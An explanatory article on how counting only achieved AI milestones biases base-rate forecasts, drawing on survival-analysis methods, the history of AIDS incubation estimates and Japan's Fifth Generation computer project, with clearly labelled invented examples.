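# Survivorship bias in base rates from past AI milestones: how unmet and abandoned goals change the estimate

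## What is a milestone base rate, and which goals does it leave out?

A milestone base rate is an estimate, based on past goals in artificial intelligence (AI), of how long such a goal takes to reach or how likely researchers are to reach it in a given year. Typical goals are beating the world champion at chess, translating between two languages, or naming the objects in a photograph. Forecasters use these estimates because nobody can work out from first principles how long a hard research problem will take to solve. The most ambitious goal they try to forecast is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

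A list of AI milestones usually includes only goals that were achieved, each with a date. Goals that researchers are still pursuing or have abandoned have no achievement date, so the average tends to omit them. This is survivorship bias, the error of counting only the cases that reached a certain outcome.

### The outside view

Forecasting from base rates is part of what psychologists call the outside view. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recounts the episode that led him and Amos Tversky to the idea. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down, without discussion, how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox answered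 that about 40% had never finished, and that the rest had needed at least seven years and, as far as he could recall, no more than ten. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later.

The two-year guess came from the inside view: the members looked at the chapters they had already written and extrapolated. Fox's figures came from the outside view, which sets aside the details of a project and asks what happened to similar ones. Those similar projects are the reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case. What comes out is a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only the category a case belongs to, and Kahneman treats it as an anchor for further adjustment. (Fox rated the team slightly below average, so the adjustment here made a grim forecast a little worse.)

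Fox knew the history of the other teams and had still written down a figure close to everyone else's. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes this as a general habit among decision makers, who treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

For AI milestones, the important detail is that 40% of the teams never finished. If Kahneman had asked only how long the other teams took, he would have heard "seven to ten years" and learned nothing about the teams that failed. An average over achieved AI milestones has the same limit, because it measures only how long the successful efforts took.

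### From a list of achievements to a forecast

Edge's mid-2010s essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives a short example of the method. For each of six well-publicised AI advances, it counts how many years earlier researchers had published the key algorithm and how many years earlier the key training dataset had become available.

| Advance | Year | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
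| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation into English | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's software plays 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

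On average, the milestones came about eighteen years after the algorithm and under three years after the dataset. The essay forecasts from this gap that, given the right data, machines might in a few years write long creative works at a human level, complete standardised examinations or pass the Turing test.

Every row in the table is a success. The table omits algorithms that have not yet led to a breakthrough and large datasets that produced little, so we can't tell whether a good dataset usually brings an advance within three years or only did so in the cases people remember. Language models did go on to pass many standardised examinations, but a biased sample can produce a correct forecast. Kahneman concedes the same about his textbook, saying that Fox's figures were surely accurate by fluke and that the case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds.

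The length of the wait also depends on the starting date, which for a milestone base rate is when someone poses the goal. GoogLeNet's result came 25 years after its algorithm and 4 years after its dataset. Edge also reports that in 1967 two founders of the field expected computer vision to take a single summer. Counted from that year, the wait was 47 years.

Davidson applies similar reasoning on a larger scale. To judge how hard AGI might be, he lists 11 examples of ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build, with a median completion time of 75 years. He acknowledges a selection bias in the list, since it draws on successful fields, and tries to allow for it in his more conservative estimate. It is still unclear how much correction the bias calls for.

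### Cases that are cut short and cases that are missing

An average comes out too low when slow cases cannot enter the sample, as happened with early data on COVID-19 deaths. In *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) studied 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020 and whose first day of symptoms was on record. On average, they had died 7.1 days after falling ill. But someone who fell ill on 31 March could be in the sample only if they died within five days, and because the epidemic was growing fast, recent infections made up much of the total. After the researchers allowed for the missing later deaths, using a standard curve for waiting times called the gamma distribution, their estimates of the true average ranged from 19 to 36 days.

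Such a sample is right-truncated, meaning that it includes a case only if the case ended before the study date. A list of AI achievements compiled in 2026 is also right-truncated, since it can include a goal set in 2016 only if researchers met it within ten years.

Right truncation also limits what any correction can recover. Seaman and colleagues explain that the data cannot be used to determine what share of cases last longer than the longest wait the study could have observed. Fitting a curve gives an estimate only by extrapolation. In the COVID-19 data, which covered only people who eventually died of the disease, the estimated share still alive 30 days after falling ill ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the curve and the assumptions. Most accounts date AI research from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so a list of AI achievements contains no direct evidence about goals that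 take eighty years. And just as the COVID-19 estimates leave out patients who recovered, a correction for slow AI goals leaves out goals nobody will ever meet, so a forecaster still has to ask how many of those there are.

Such a list leaves out two kinds of goals. An open goal is one that researchers are still pursuing at the date of the study and that nobody has met. A dropped goal is one that its sponsors or researchers stopped pursuing before anyone met it.

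Researchers can drop a goal without announcing it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covers 3,765 AI benchmarks, the standard tests that research groups use to compare their systems. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. Researchers had probably abandoned some of the rest, but the figure doesn't show how many, because a benchmark may also have few results if it is new or if an early system solved it.

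An analyst who knows about an open goal can keep it in the data. If someone posed it 43 years ago, its duration is at least 43 years. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that it has lasted at least a certain time and nobody has observed its end. Truncation, by contrast, leaves a case out of the data altogether, and the analyst may not know that it exists. The same unmet goal would be right-censored in a list of everything researchers attempted but missing from a list of everything they achieved.

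Deleting censored cases shortens the estimated duration, because long durations are more likely than short ones to run past the end of a study. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated cases, about 31% of them censored. The true median was 25. Deleting the censored cases gave an estimate of about 22, while a method that kept them gave 25.1.

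Dropped goals are harder to handle because the usual methods assume that a case which leaves the study early is as likely to reach the outcome later as a case which stays. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of patients who withdraw from a clinical trial because their condition is worsening. Their withdrawal is related to their prospects, so the standard methods are no longer valid. This is called informative censoring, and it plausibly applies whenever researchers drop a goal because it looks hopeless.

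### Ten invented goals

The ten goals below are invented to show the arithmetic. The figures are the years from when each goal was posed until researchers met or dropped it or, for open goals, until the date of the study.

| Outcome (invented data) | Number of goals | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 5 | 5, 12, 20, 39, 58 |
| Open | 4 | 29, 43, 60, 67 |
| Dropped | 1 | 10 |

A forecaster working from a list of achievements sees only the first row. The mean of those five durations is 26.8 years and the median is 20. For a comparable goal posed in 2026, adding the mean gives about 2053 and adding the median gives 2046.

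The second row is hard to reconcile with those dates, because all four open goals have already been open for more than 26.8 years, and two of them have been open longer than the slowest success took.

Besides averaging such a list, one can summarise it with a hazard rate, the chance per year that researchers meet a goal they have not yet met. If that chance is constant, one can estimate it by dividing the number of goals met by the exposure, which is the number of years researchers spent pursuing goals they had not yet met, summed across all the goals. Epidemiologists call this exposure person-time. *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, a study of blood donors in Benin, calculates the infection rate by dividing the number of new infections by the total years between the donors' first and last donations. The forecaster who knows only the successful AI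 goals divides 5 by 134 years and gets about 3.7% a year. This rate is too high because the 134 years leave out the time researchers spent on the other five goals.

The survival function gives the share of goals still unmet a given number of years after someone posed them. At five years, it is 0.9 for the full invented list and 0.8 for the successes alone. The gap matters more later on, because a survival function built only from successes must fall to zero at 58 years, when the last of them was achieved, as though no goal could take longer.

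Mathematics has a base rate that counts unsolved problems. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when mathematicians had proposed and resolved them, and kept the unresolved ones in the calculation as censored cases. The resulting survival function halves about every 117 years, a hazard rate of roughly 0.6% a year. Davidson, who puts the annual rate at about 1 in 170, considers these the best data among his four reference classes for AGI, but also the least informative, because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

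### Two ways for the record to mislead

Critics argue that base rates built only from the durations of met goals make AI problems look easier than they were. This is clearly true of the invented list. Whether it matters much for real AI goals depends on how many goals the usual lists omit and how long researchers had worked on those goals.

Adding unmet goals improves an estimate only if they are a fair sample of all unmet goals, and people may remember a spectacular failure better than a modest goal that researchers met on time. Bergal describes biases in both directions for mathematics. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, which makes solution times look short, but an especially hard conjecture may be more notable, which makes them look long. In AI, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early predictions and found that later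 writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best known. A list of unmet goals that includes these exaggerated versions would make AI progress look slower than it was.

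## How far does counting only achieved goals shorten the estimate?

The size of the bias depends on how hard the goals are and how long people have worked on them. In a simple model, researchers pose a set of goals on the same day, every goal has the same constant hazard rate λ, and an analyst checks the results τ years later. The average time to meet a goal is 1/λ, so a chance of 1% a year means an average of 100 years. The analyst sees only the goals that researchers met within τ years. The examples below use τ = 70 because AI research is about 70 years old, counting from the Dartmouth conference.

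### All goals posed at once

Let p be the share of goals that researchers meet within the window, and m the average time those goals took. The other goals have each lasted τ years already. Under a constant hazard rate, past failure leaves the outlook unchanged, so they will need another 1/λ years on average. The true mean combines both groups in proportion to their size:

1/λ = p × m + (1 − p) × (τ + 1/λ)

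Rearranging gives the average that the analyst sees:

m = 1/λ − τ × (1 − p)/p

The last fraction is the number of unmet goals for every met one. Under a constant hazard rate it equals 1/(e^(λτ) − 1), where e is about 2.718, so the formula becomes

m = 1/λ − τ/(e^(λτ) − 1)

If the true mean is 100 years, λτ is 0.7 and e^0.7 is about 2.014. Subtracting 70/1.014, or 69 years, leaves an observed average of 31 years. The table gives the result for other true means.

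| True mean (years) | Share of goals met within 70 years | Average among met goals (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.9 |
| 30 | 90% | 22.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 31.0 |
| 300 | 21% | 33.6 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 34.6 |

Counting only achieved goals shortens the estimated time by a quarter when goals take 30 years on average, and by almost 90% when they take 300 years.

The expected average time for achieved goals is always below 35 years, half the 70-year window. When goals are very hard, the few that researchers achieve are about as likely to be achieved in year 5 as in year 65, and dates spread evenly over 70 years average 35. The average then depends almost entirely on the length of the window. We can use a list of achieved goals to distinguish goals that take ten years from goals that take thirty, but hardly to distinguish goals that take a century from goals that are nearly impossible.

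With a short list of met goals, chance variation hides the small remaining difference between the 100-year and 300-year cases. Individual durations in each case have a standard deviation of about 20 years, while the averages differ by only 2.7 years. An analyst would need more than 200 met goals for that difference to be twice the standard error (the typical chance error in an average).

One could still put the observed average into the formula and solve for λ. Deemer and Votaw (1955), in *Estimation of Parameters of Truncated or Censored Exponential Distributions*, worked out such estimates for bombing accuracy and for tests of how long equipment lasts. For hard goals, however, chance can push the observed average to 35 years or more. No positive λ then solves the equation, and the best-fitting hazard rate is zero, which would imply that nobody could ever meet such a goal. Suich and Rutemiller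 (1982) found that severe truncation often produces this result, even in large samples. With twenty met goals and a true mean of 300 years, it would happen nearly four times in ten.

*Censored lifespans in a double-truncated sample* (Sieg, Toparkus and Weißbach, 2025) uses a related model for the lifespans of German companies, where the number of companies missing from the data is unknown. The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. This result is much less reassuring for a list of a few dozen AI milestones than for a large business register.

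Real lists also mix easy goals with hard ones, which makes the bias worse. Suppose half the goals take 10 years on average and half take 300, so the true mean is 155 years. After 70 years, researchers have met nearly all the easy goals and about a fifth of the hard ones. Easy goals then make up five in six of the achievements, and the average time for the achieved goals is 14 years.

The hazard rate is unlikely to be exactly constant, because researchers build on earlier work. Without that assumption, the ceiling changes but still exists. If the hazard rate grew with the square of the time since someone posed the goal, the average among very hard goals would approach 52.5 years instead of 35. A simulation in the *coxrt vignette*, the guide to a software package for right-truncated data, uses a hazard rate that rises in this way to compare two groups whose rates differ by a factor of more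 than seven. The groups' durations look clearly different in the sample when the window is long, but almost identical when it is very short.

### Goals posed over many years

AI researchers did not pose all their goals in 1956, so suppose instead that they posed them evenly over the 70 years. A goal that took 50 years to meet can be on the list only if someone posed it in the first 20 years, whereas one that took 5 years could date from any of the first 65. In general, a goal that takes t years to meet has τ − t possible starting years, so the list underrepresents long durations even more than it would if all the goals dated from 1956.

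For very hard goals, the number of achievements falls linearly with duration, from a maximum at zero to none at 70 years. The average duration is then τ/3, or about 23 years. True means of 30, 100 and 300 years give observed averages of about 16, 21 and 22 years. An average of twenty-odd years for achieved AI goals is therefore weak evidence of how hard they were, because any set of sufficiently hard goals would give a similar figure in a field of this age.

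The number of new goals posed each year has probably grown, which shortens the average further because recent goals are counted only if they were achieved quickly. If that number grew by 5% a year, a true mean of 100 years would give an observed average of about 14 years.

Epidemiologists see the same effect when an outbreak is spreading. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an analysis of early COVID-19 cases in which correcting for truncation raised the average time from infection to symptoms from 3.49 to 4.69 days. Without the correction, a 10-day quarantine would have seemed long enough to cover 99% of cases, but the corrected estimate was 14 days. They also report that ignoring truncation can shorten the estimated average by up to half when an epidemic grows fast and the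 delays are fairly long. For the invented AI goals, the estimate is shortened even more because their true durations are longer than the whole period of observation.

Staggered starting dates can also make progress seem to accelerate. The next table groups goals by the year researchers posed them, as seen from 2026. The hazard rate is always 1% a year, so the true mean time to achieve a goal is 100 years.

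| Year posed | Longest duration that can appear | Share met by 2026 | Average among met goals (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 years | 50% | 31 |
| 1976 | 50 years | 39% | 23 |
| 1996 | 30 years | 26% | 14 |
| 2016 | 10 years | 10% | 5 |

The recent durations are short only because of truncation; researchers solve problems no faster than before. Someone who saw only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that researchers now solve problems six times as fast as the founders of the field did. Seaman and colleagues note that, among COVID-19 deaths, people who fell ill on 31 March would likewise show a shorter average time to death than people who fell ill on 20 March, even if the disease took equally long in both groups.

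Sorting the goals by year of achievement creates the opposite illusion, that progress is slowing down. If researchers posed the first goals in 1956, a goal they met in 1966 took at most ten years, while one they met in 2026 may have taken seventy. Under the same constant hazard rate, the average duration would rise from 5 years for goals met in 1966 to 31 years for those met in 2026. So a trend in the durations of met goals, in either direction, is weak evidence about the pace of research unless the analyst has corrected for truncation. Charniga and colleagues generally recommend grouping cases by starting date and then making that correction.

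### How AIDS researchers corrected for missing cases

In the 1980s epidemiologists needed to know the incubation period of AIDS, the time from HIV infection to the disease. For most patients nobody knew the date of infection, but for people infected by a blood transfusion, it was the date of the transfusion. However, researchers could identify these people only once they had fallen ill, and nobody knew how many other recipients carried the virus without symptoms.

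The earliest cases of transfusion-associated AIDS made the incubation period look short. *Acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (AIDS) associated with transfusions* (1984) describes 18 patients who had received blood in the five years before they fell ill. The median time from transfusion to diagnosis was 27.5 months. Patients with an incubation period of ten years could not have appeared in that group.

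Later analyses tried to correct for the missing cases, but at first their results differed widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, cite earlier estimates of 4.5 and 15 years for the mean. They estimated 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59, and about 2 years for children under 5. Studies that followed infected people over time later found medians of roughly 8 to 11 years for most adults before effective treatment. The corrected figure for adults was therefore in about the right range, and several times the median among the first 18 patients.

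Medley and colleagues reached their estimate by modelling the incubation period. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, developed a method that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. Its main step is to reverse time. An analyst who counts forwards from infection is missing every case that ran past the end of the study. If the analyst instead counts backwards from the end of the study, the cases with the longest incubation periods come first and each case enters the data late, which statisticians already knew how to handle. Seaman and colleagues trace the estimator to a 1971 paper on quasars by Lynden-Bell.

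A small invented list of AI goals, viewed from 2026, shows how the calculation works. It contains achievements only.

| Year posed (invented data) | Met within 20 years | Met after 21–40 years | Met after 41–60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1986 | 5 | 3 | could not yet appear |
| 2006 | 5 | could not yet appear | could not yet appear |

A plain count finds that 15 of the 23 achievements, or 65%, took 20 years or less. The reverse-time method begins with the longest durations and compares them only with goals old enough to have shown them:

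1. Only the ten goals from 1966 could have taken 41–60 years, and two of them did. So 80% of goals met within 60 years took no more than 40.
2. The goals from 1966 and 1986 could both have taken 21–40 years. Of the 16 that researchers met within 40 years, ten took no more than 20, which is 62.5%.
3. Multiplying 80% by 62.5% gives 50%. Half of the goals met within 60 years took 20 years or less, compared with 65% in the plain count.

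With the middle of each interval as the duration, the average rises from about 19 years to 24. The method also removes the apparent speed-up, because it never compares a goal from 2006 with durations that goal has not had time to reach.

The corrected figures still describe only goals that researchers meet within 60 years. The first row of the table would read 5, 3, 2 if researchers posed ten goals in 1966 and met all of them, and it could read the same if they posed ten thousand and met ten. This is because, as Seaman and colleagues show, dividing every goal's chance of success by the same number leaves the proportions among the successes unchanged. The share of goals that take longer than 60 years, including those that nobody ever meets, could therefore be anything from almost none to almost all.

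The AIDS researchers faced the same limit. In *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment* (1989), Kalbfleisch and Lawless analysed the American transfusion cases and found that some quantities were easy to estimate without assuming a particular curve, but the total number of infected people and the percentiles of the incubation period were not. Those percentiles include the median, the time by which half of infected people fall ill.

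The reason is that the data cover a short period relative to the incubation time of AIDS. One version of the American data, which *Semiparametric tail-index estimation for randomly right-truncated heavy-tailed data* (2021) reuses, covers 258 adults who developed AIDS by 30 June 1986 and counts time from 1 April 1978. That window is just over eight years, about the same as the mean incubation period that Medley and colleagues estimated. With a mean that long, many incubation periods must exceed the window, and beyond it the estimate depends on the curve the analyst chose. For European data, *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (Downs, Ancelle-Park and colleagues, 1991) reports median incubation periods for adults from 6.5 to 11 years, depending on the curve and the latest year of diagnosis included.

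A cautious analyst can try several values for the share of cases beyond the window and see how much the estimate changes. The *coxrt vignette* does this for transfusion patients infected from 1983 onwards, comparing the hazard rates of two age groups. The estimated rates differ by a factor of 3.2 if no incubation period is longer than the window, but by a factor of 7.7 if 55% of periods in the reference group are longer, and the data cannot show which assumption is correct.

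### What a count of all goals adds

The missing information is the number of goals that people posed, whether or not anyone met them. When all the goals started together, rearranging the formula shows how to use it:

true mean = average among met goals + τ × (unmet goals ÷ met goals)

The estimated mean time to meet a goal is the total exposure (the years all goals spent open, including those still unmet) divided by the number of met goals. It is the inverse of the hazard rate. Suppose an analyst has a list of 20 achievements that took 32 years on average. If researchers posed 40 goals 70 years ago and the other 20 are still unmet, the estimated mean is 102 years. If they posed 60, it is 172 years, and if they posed 100, it is 312 years. These estimates differ because the number of unmet goals differs.

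Even a rough count of unmet goals is useful. In this example, counting 30 unmet goals instead of 20 would raise the estimate from 102 to 137 years. That 35-year error is half the error of reporting 32 years. For goals posed evenly over 70 years, the share that researchers have met also varies much more with the true mean than the average duration does. The share is 61% for a true mean of 30 years, 28% for 100 and 11% for 300.

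Manufacturers face this problem when they estimate how long their products last. Ghosh (2010), in *An imputation-based approach for parameter estimation in the presence of ambiguous censoring*, studied 400 furnace parts from a single batch, of which 133 had failed. The manufacturer knew when those 133 parts had been installed, but not whether each of the others was in use in a house or still in a warehouse. Treating the failed parts as a truncated sample gave an initial failure rate of 0.51 per unit of time. Ghosh then used the number of parts shipped and simulated installation dates for those that were probably in use, which lowered the estimated rate to 0.079, less than a sixth of the first figure.

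The first estimate corrected for truncation, but it treated every part as if it had been in use for the whole study. A forecaster could easily make the same mistake with AI goals. Suppose goals were posed evenly over 70 years and the true mean time to achieve them is 100 years. The goals achieved so far would have taken about 21 years on average. Correcting this average with the formula for goals that were all posed 70 years ago would raise the estimate only to 26 years, about a quarter of the true mean. So the forecaster needs the date each goal was posed as well as the number of goals.

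With both, the forecaster can treat the unmet goals as right-censored and estimate the share still unmet at any point within the window, but not beyond it. If researchers have met 50 of 100 goals after 70 years, the other 50 may take longer or may be impossible, and a forecaster who uses a constant hazard rate assumes they will take longer.

The count also has to include goals that researchers gave up on. A goal they dropped after ten years adds ten years of exposure, whereas one they have pursued since 1956 adds seventy, so the forecaster needs to know when the work stopped.

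## What happened to the goals of Japan's Fifth Generation project and other dropped programmes?

In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, a Japanese planning committee announced a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. Engineers grouped computers into generations by their components, from the vacuum tubes of the first to the dense chips of the fourth, and the committee called its design the fifth. The Fifth Generation project met some of its many goals and dropped others, so an analyst has to track each goal separately. A single entry marked "failed" in a list of AI goals would hide the ones the project met.

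### What the planners promised

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the Fifth Generation project. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an official account that about a hundred committee members held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* contains their preliminary report and the conference papers.

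The central idea was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers questions by drawing inferences from them. Given a list of people's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out who someone's grandparents are. The planners wanted a machine with about a thousand processors drawing inferences in parallel. They expected it to support tasks that depend on knowledge, such as translation.

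The plan contained 27 smaller projects, most of them with schedules and numerical targets. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, goes through them in detail. These were the main ones:

| Aim | Target |
|---|---|
| Inference machine | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second |
| Translation | 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation |
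| Question answering | 5,000-word vocabulary and 10,000 inference rules |
| Speech | A typewriter that takes dictation, with a 10,000-word vocabulary |
| Pictures | A store of 100,000 images, with a few seconds to analyse a new one and 0.1 seconds to retrieve an old one |
| Go | A program that plays at amateur grade 1 |

In 1984, Gaines thought several of these targets were fairly modest. One commercial program for configuring computers already used about 2,500 rules. American researchers had comfortably met a 1971 goal of understanding connected speech on a restricted subject, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and under 10% error. Gaines also noted that the picture target mostly concerned storing and retrieving images, and doubted that the project would attempt general computer vision.

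The planners' general statements were much bolder. In a passage Gaines quotes, Moto-oka wrote that the systems' intelligence would "be greatly improved to match that of a human being". The magazine Creative Computing (1984) told American readers to expect computers that could converse in natural language, understand speech and pictures, learn and make decisions.

Outside scientists who evaluated the project in 1992 disagreed about how seriously to take such statements. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, called the original plan "rather broad and fuzzy", with some apparently grandiose objectives. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the public had mistaken a vision for the project's final targets. The numerical targets are a better basis for a list of goals because they can be checked, but they are easier to meet than the goals most people remember.

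### How the list of aims shrank

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982 with 40 researchers on loan from industry. It completed the first stage on schedule, but the project had lost several of its aims by August 1984, when *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984) summarised a New York Times story about its budget. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the research director, said that funding for vision, speech understanding and translation had been cut drastically. The project had kept reasoning, written language and intelligent programming.

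Officials said it was natural to narrow vague goals and that the first funding proposals had been too generous. They also noted that private companies were already studying the problems ICOT was giving up, that qualified researchers were scarcer than money, and that the government was trying to reduce a large deficit. None of these reasons shows that the aims were impossible.

It is hard to say exactly when the project dropped translation. In a Creative Computing interview, also published in August 1984, Fuchi said that his researchers were still working on Japanese-English translation. Three years later, in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) told a conference of translation researchers that the project "does not directly include machine translation", though he described translation as a likely future application. He also said that work on large electronic dictionaries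 had moved from the project to a separate national institute. An analyst who read only this paper would not learn that translation had once had a numerical target.

The end of the speech goal is even harder to date. Funding for speech shrank in 1984, but Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that MITI had approved the final stage, from 1989 to 1992, and that the finished machine was supposed to interpret human speech. An analyst could therefore record the goal as dropped in 1984 or as unmet when the whole project ended in 1993.

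### What the project delivered

By the end of the project, ICOT had built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors and another with 256. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, credits them with 100 million inferences a second and calls the overall research "a superb result". That speed is at the bottom of the planned range. The largest machine had about half the planned thousand processors, although the number had grown quickly since the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on a version with 64. The machines also used their processors efficiently, running a theorem-proving program 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one.

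ICOT concluded that the project had "achieved its initial goal", but Yuji Yamadori, a director at the agency that ran the planning study, wrote, according to Kahaner, that it had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent". The project cost about 54 billion yen over eleven years, which Ishikawa (1993) converts to $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

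Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints part of a harsher New York Times story from June 1992, which reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japanese industry wanted. Fuchi told the newspaper that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

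Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The evaluators were mostly judging research on logic programming and parallel computers, and their praise for it is well founded. Companies were judging whether they could sell the machines. The outside evaluation *Report on ICOT* traces the machines' lack of commercial appeal to the decision to use specialised processors, which had too small a market to compete with mass-produced ones. Bibel put the economic impact at close to zero in 1992, but thought this was the wrong test for basic research. To calculate a milestone base rate, an analyst needs to know whether and when anyone reached the stated target, rather than how good the research was or how well the machines sold.

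### Aims that other researchers met later

Researchers elsewhere eventually met most of the aims that the project missed, almost always with methods that learn from data instead of applying rules written by experts. The dates below are approximate, and several are open to dispute. Conversation is included because the publicity promised it, although it had no numerical target. Aims without a clear test, such as a better program for algebra, are left out.

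| Aim announced in 1981 | Result within the project | Later achievement | Years from 1981 until met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference machine | Met in 1992, if speed is the test | | 11 |
| Dictation | Funding cut in 1984 | 1997, with statistical models of speech | 16 |
| Go at amateur grade 1 | Unmet at the end | About 2009, with random simulated games | 28 |
| Question answering | Experimental systems only | 2011, with statistical scoring of possible answers | 30 |
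| Picture understanding | Funding cut in 1984 | 2014, with neural networks | 33 |
| Translation | Funding cut in 1984 | 2016, with neural networks | 35 |
| Conversation | Unmet at the end | 2022, with a large language model | 41 |

In 1997, companies began to sell dictation programs with large vocabularies that let people speak without pausing between words. If pauses are acceptable, IBM met the aim earlier, in the second half of the 1980s, when its experimental Tangora system recognised about 20,000 English words. The Fifth Generation project was still running at that time.

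The date when the picture goal was met depends on whether one uses its numerical target or its title. By 2001, Google's image search covered about 250 million pictures, far more than the planned 100,000, but it found them mainly through the text around them. Computers did not recognise what a photograph contains at close to human level until about 2014, the date Edge gives for GoogLeNet.

The translation goal is difficult to date because "90% accuracy" has no agreed meaning. Edge credits Google with a milestone in translating Arabic and Chinese in 2005. A safer date for the planners' purpose is 2016, when Google introduced its neural system for Japanese and several other languages. A strict reader could require a controlled comparison with human translators on cost and accuracy, and choose a later year.

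The date for question answering is that of Watson's Jeopardy! win. ICOT had built DUALS, an experimental system for understanding written text, and a sympathetic analyst might argue that such work came close to the much narrower target set in 1981. The date for conversation is clearer, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Fifth Generation project had closed in March 1993, so its sponsors stopped funding this aim about twelve years after announcing it. Other researchers met it forty-one years after the announcement.

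By contrast, ICOT more or less built the inference machine it had promised, but hardly anyone used it. In a two-year follow-on project, ICOT moved its software to ordinary computers. Machines with thousands of processors later became common, but they mostly do arithmetic for graphics, scientific simulation and neural networks, and hardly any run logic programs.

### How the coding changes the durations

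An analyst can get very different estimates from these seven aims. In the next table, the estimated mean is again the exposure (total years) divided by the number of aims met.

| Method | Aims met | Total years | Estimated mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only aims that the project met | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Count every aim until the project met or stopped funding it | 1 | 56 | 56 |
| Follow every aim until anyone met it | 7 | 194 | 28 |
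| Follow every aim, with the earliest plausible dates | 7 | 160 | 23 |

Counting only the project's own success gives an estimate of 11 years, well under half the average from following all seven aims. This is the usual survivorship bias. Including the dropped aims but ending observation when funding ended gives 56 years, twice the follow-up average. Little happened in the first decade, and researchers met the other aims between years 16 and 41, so a constant hazard rate estimated from the early years misses the later progress. Adding dropped goals therefore lengthens an estimate but does not necessarily make it more accurate.

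The 56-year figure is also fragile because it depends on a single success. If the analyst accepts ICOT's question-answering work as meeting the target in 1992, the estimate falls to about 28 years. If the project dropped translation in 1987 but kept speech until 1993, the estimate rises to 68 years. If the inference machine needed a thousand processors to count as a success, the project met none of its seven aims and the estimated hazard rate is zero.

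The disputed dates of the later achievements matter little by comparison. Taking 2005 for translation, 2001 for pictures and about 1987 for dictation lowers the follow-up average from 28 years to 23. If the analyst also counts Moto-oka's remark about matching human intelligence as a goal still unmet in 2026, it adds 45 years without a success and raises the original average from 28 years to 34.

The choice between these methods depends on whether the forecast is about one sponsor's success or anyone's. For a ministry that wants to know whether its own ten-year programme will meet its goals, the relevant record is the project's, which shows at most one success in seven. A forecaster who wants to know when anyone will solve a problem should keep tracking the goal after a sponsor leaves, since other groups often continue. For example, IBM kept studying speech throughout the 1980s, and hobbyists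 kept writing Go programs.

A sponsor's departure is even less informative when the end date was planned. The evaluation *FGCS Assessment* (1992) argues that ten years is not very long for basic research, and that many subjects in computer science took longer to mature. MITI had set the project's length before ICOT began, then extended it by a year. The project's closure shows that the funding period was over, but it is very little evidence of how close the remaining goals were.

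### Three other programmes with documented endings

Sponsors had already given up on machine translation once. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed it in a 1949 memorandum, and the US government later funded research. By 1962 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the leading researchers, had concluded that full automation was "wholly utopian", because readers bring background knowledge and plausible reasoning to a text. In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's account that the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The sponsors left because the goal looked too hard, so their departure was evidence about its difficulty, unlike MITI's budget cuts.

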